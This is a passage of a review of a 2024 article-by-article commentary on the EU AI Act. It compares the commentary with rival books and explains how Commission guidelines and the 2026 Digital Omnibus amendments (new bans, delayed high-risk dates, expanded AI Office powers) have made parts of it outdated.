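The publisher calls the commentary "the first book to offer" its kind of analysis. This is probably true of English-language books that go through the final text article by article, since the main rivals appeared nearly a year later or more. It may not be true for Europe as a whole, because commentaries on the Act also came out in German and Spanish in 2024, and any published before 22 November would have been earlier.

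### The English-language alternatives

The most similar book is Feiler, Forgó and Nebel (2025), which is only 500 pages long. It opens with about sixty pages on how the Act works, including who supervises whom, how high the fines are and how private individuals can enforce their rights, and then reprints the articles with comments. It is recommended in the university's record particularly to businesses that want initial guidance and pragmatic solutions, and a company without a legal department would probably find it more useful than the larger book. However, it has much less room for difficult points. It is also a poor source of second opinions on the definitions in Article 3, because Feiler co-wrote the chapter on them in the larger book.

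Michèle Finck wrote *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Oxford University Press) alone. It is about half as long as the Kluwer commentary and follows the same order, but it introduces each part of the Act, which helps readers who don't yet know how the articles fit together. A general chapter covers the Act's history, regulatory theory, geopolitics and the status of recitals. Finck gives the definitions in Article 3 nearly 300 numbered paragraphs, probably more space than the 38 pages they get in the Kluwer book. But as a single author, she cannot match the range of experience in the Kluwer book, where some contributors have litigated for an EU authority and others have advised AI developers.

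Malgieri, González Fuster and colleagues (2026) organise their 728-page book by theme. One chapter covers the Act's whole approach to risk, from the classification rules in Articles 6 and 7 to risk management in Article 9 and transparency in Article 50. Another is about how a law can regulate product safety and fundamental rights at once. The book also covers how the Act interacts with the GDPR and with the EU's laws on online platforms and digital markets. Someone writing a thesis or a policy paper might well prefer it, though it is less suited to looking up a single article.

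The Cambridge Commentary appears online in instalments, beginning with Chapter V on general-purpose AI models. It presents competing interpretations, which can help a lawyer predict what the other side will argue. Online publication should make it easier to keep current than a bound book, but it can't replace a commentary on the whole Act until many more instalments are out. Wendt and Wendt's commentary also dates from 2026, and one by Ebers was due in November.

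Later books on the Act may also be out of date, because the EU amended it in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. Feiler and colleagues' book came out the month before the Commission proposed the amendment, and Malgieri and colleagues' came out two months before its adoption. Finck's table of contents still lists the original eight bans and none of the articles that the Omnibus added. Readers of any of these books have to consult the Omnibus itself for the amended provisions.

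### What the Commission has added

Two sets of guidelines from February 2025 are directly relevant to the commentary's chapters on Articles 3 and 5. One covers what counts as an AI system, the first term defined in Article 3. The other covers the practices banned by Article 5 and, according to the European Commission, gives legal explanations and practical examples.

Guidelines on general-purpose AI models followed in July 2025. *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2025) lists them as C(2025) 5045. Under their rough test, a model is general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can produce language, or images or video from text. The Act's own definition contains no such number. A developer with a medium-sized model would therefore start from a figure that a book written in 2024 could not have discussed.

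A third set of guidelines covers Article 6, which contains the rules for classifying a system as high-risk. It was still a draft in summer 2026, according to *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss. Most companies' questions begin with Article 6, so this set may become the most widely used.

This doesn't make any chapter wrong, since a court may still prefer a good argument from 2024 to the Commission's view. But a lawyer who relies on such an argument has to tell the client that the Commission disagrees, which the lawyer can't learn from the book.

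### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Commission proposed the Omnibus on 19 November 2025, just under a year after the book was published. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The official text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amends 36 of the Act's 113 articles and adds six articles (4a, 60a and 75a to 75d) and a fourteenth annex.

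About a third of the commentary's chapters therefore deal with wording that is no longer fully in force. The damage varies a lot. In Article 1 the Omnibus only adds a mention of mid-sized companies, while it rewrites most of Article 75. These are some of the changes that matter most to readers:

| Article | What changed | What the 2024 chapter lacks or gets wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | Companies must support their staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee any particular level | It explains a stricter duty |
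| 5 | New bans cover intimate images made without consent and child sexual abuse material | It has nothing on these; the eight older bans are unchanged |
| 10 | The exception for using sensitive personal data to find bias moves to Article 4a and covers more companies | It comments on a deleted paragraph, though the main conditions survive in Article 4a |
| 60 | Companies may also test AI in products such as medical devices under real-world conditions | It describes a narrower permission |
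| 63 | Simplified quality management is open to small and medium-sized firms, not just the smallest | It leaves out many firms that now qualify |
| 75 | The Commission's AI Office becomes the only supervisor of more AI systems | It may name the wrong authority |
| 113 | The rules on high-risk systems apply later | It gives the old dates |

The rules for the high-risk uses in Annex III, such as sorting CVs, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products under the safety laws in Annex I, the date moves from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. According to the recitals, the delay is due to late technical standards and to member states that were slow to set up their authorities. The change affects Pehlivan's chapter on Article 113 most. The chapters on human oversight and record-keeping still explain the duties correctly but give the wrong starting date.

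The delay also makes Article 111 more valuable to companies. High-risk systems already on the market before the new dates are exempt from the rules unless their design changes significantly, although providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A recital in the Omnibus goes further by allowing a company that has lawfully sold one unit of a given type and model to keep selling identical units after the deadline. A rival that had paid for full compliance could argue that the recital goes beyond the amended article, which doesn't mention types or models, and that EU product law usually applies to each unit separately. The commentary's chapter on Article 111 predates this issue.

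The new bans have applied since 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). They are easy to apply to an app sold for undressing people in photos, but harder to apply to a general image generator. The generator's provider breaks the law if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. A user breaks it only by using the system for that purpose. A lawyer advising the provider therefore has to judge whether the system's filters and refusals are good enough, and the commentary's long chapter on Article 5 offers no direct help with that technical question.

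AI in a product counts as high-risk only if it is a safety component or the product itself, and the product needs an outside conformity assessment. The Omnibus narrows the definition of a safety component. AI that sends the nearest lift cabin to a waiting passenger normally falls outside the definition because it serves efficiency, while AI that stops the doors from closing on someone falls inside it. Software sold as a convenience still counts if its failure would endanger health and safety. The chapters on Articles 3 and 6 need correcting on this point, and a manufacturer that relied on them could take on duties it doesn't have.

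Most of the Act no longer applies directly to AI in machinery such as industrial robots. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to the EU's machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. Because these requirements must reflect Articles 8 to 15 of the Act, the commentary's chapters on those articles are still of some use to robot makers. But readers won't learn from the chapter on Article 9 that its duty now reaches robot makers through the machinery rules.

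The 2024 book does not cover the AI Office's new role and powers. If a company builds a chatbot on its own general-purpose model, the Office alone now supervises it, except in areas such as critical infrastructure and the courts. The same applies when the model and the chatbot come from different companies in one corporate group, and to AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. If a retailer builds a chatbot on someone else's model, a national authority normally still supervises it. Four new articles after Article 75 let the Office enter business premises, seal records and accept binding promises from companies. The Office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover.

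Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the EU has only gained time. She wanted lighter rules for high-risk systems, so she considers the changes a failure. The core requirements explained in the commentary are still in place, which is fairly good news for its owners. Raposo is right about much of the high-risk chapter, but "cosmetic" understates the significance of the new bans and the AI Office's powers.

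Other parts of the book are still largely up to date. Of the fourteen articles that govern the developer of a large language model, the Omnibus amends only Article 56, on codes of practice. In Article 50, it changes only the paragraph on codes of practice and not the chatbot rule that Gils discusses, though Article 111 now gives providers of older generative systems until 2 December 2026 to mark their output. In Article 17, on quality management, it rewrites one paragraph to mention smaller companies, so Karathanasis's chapter needs little updating.

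### No second edition yet

There is no sign of a second edition or of updates to the e-book. In June 2026 the British legal bookseller Wildy still listed the November 2024 e-book. The companion Primer by Pehlivan and colleagues also predates the Omnibus.

The editors have some reason to delay a new edition. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where some of the Act's duties can be limited because product safety laws already offer enough protection. It must also publish guidelines on combining the Act with those laws by 1 August 2027 and, by 2 September, guidance on monitoring systems after sale. An edition that went to press before these documents appeared would not cover them. One published much later would not be available when the first high-risk rules start to apply on 2 December 2027, which is when lawyers will need it most.
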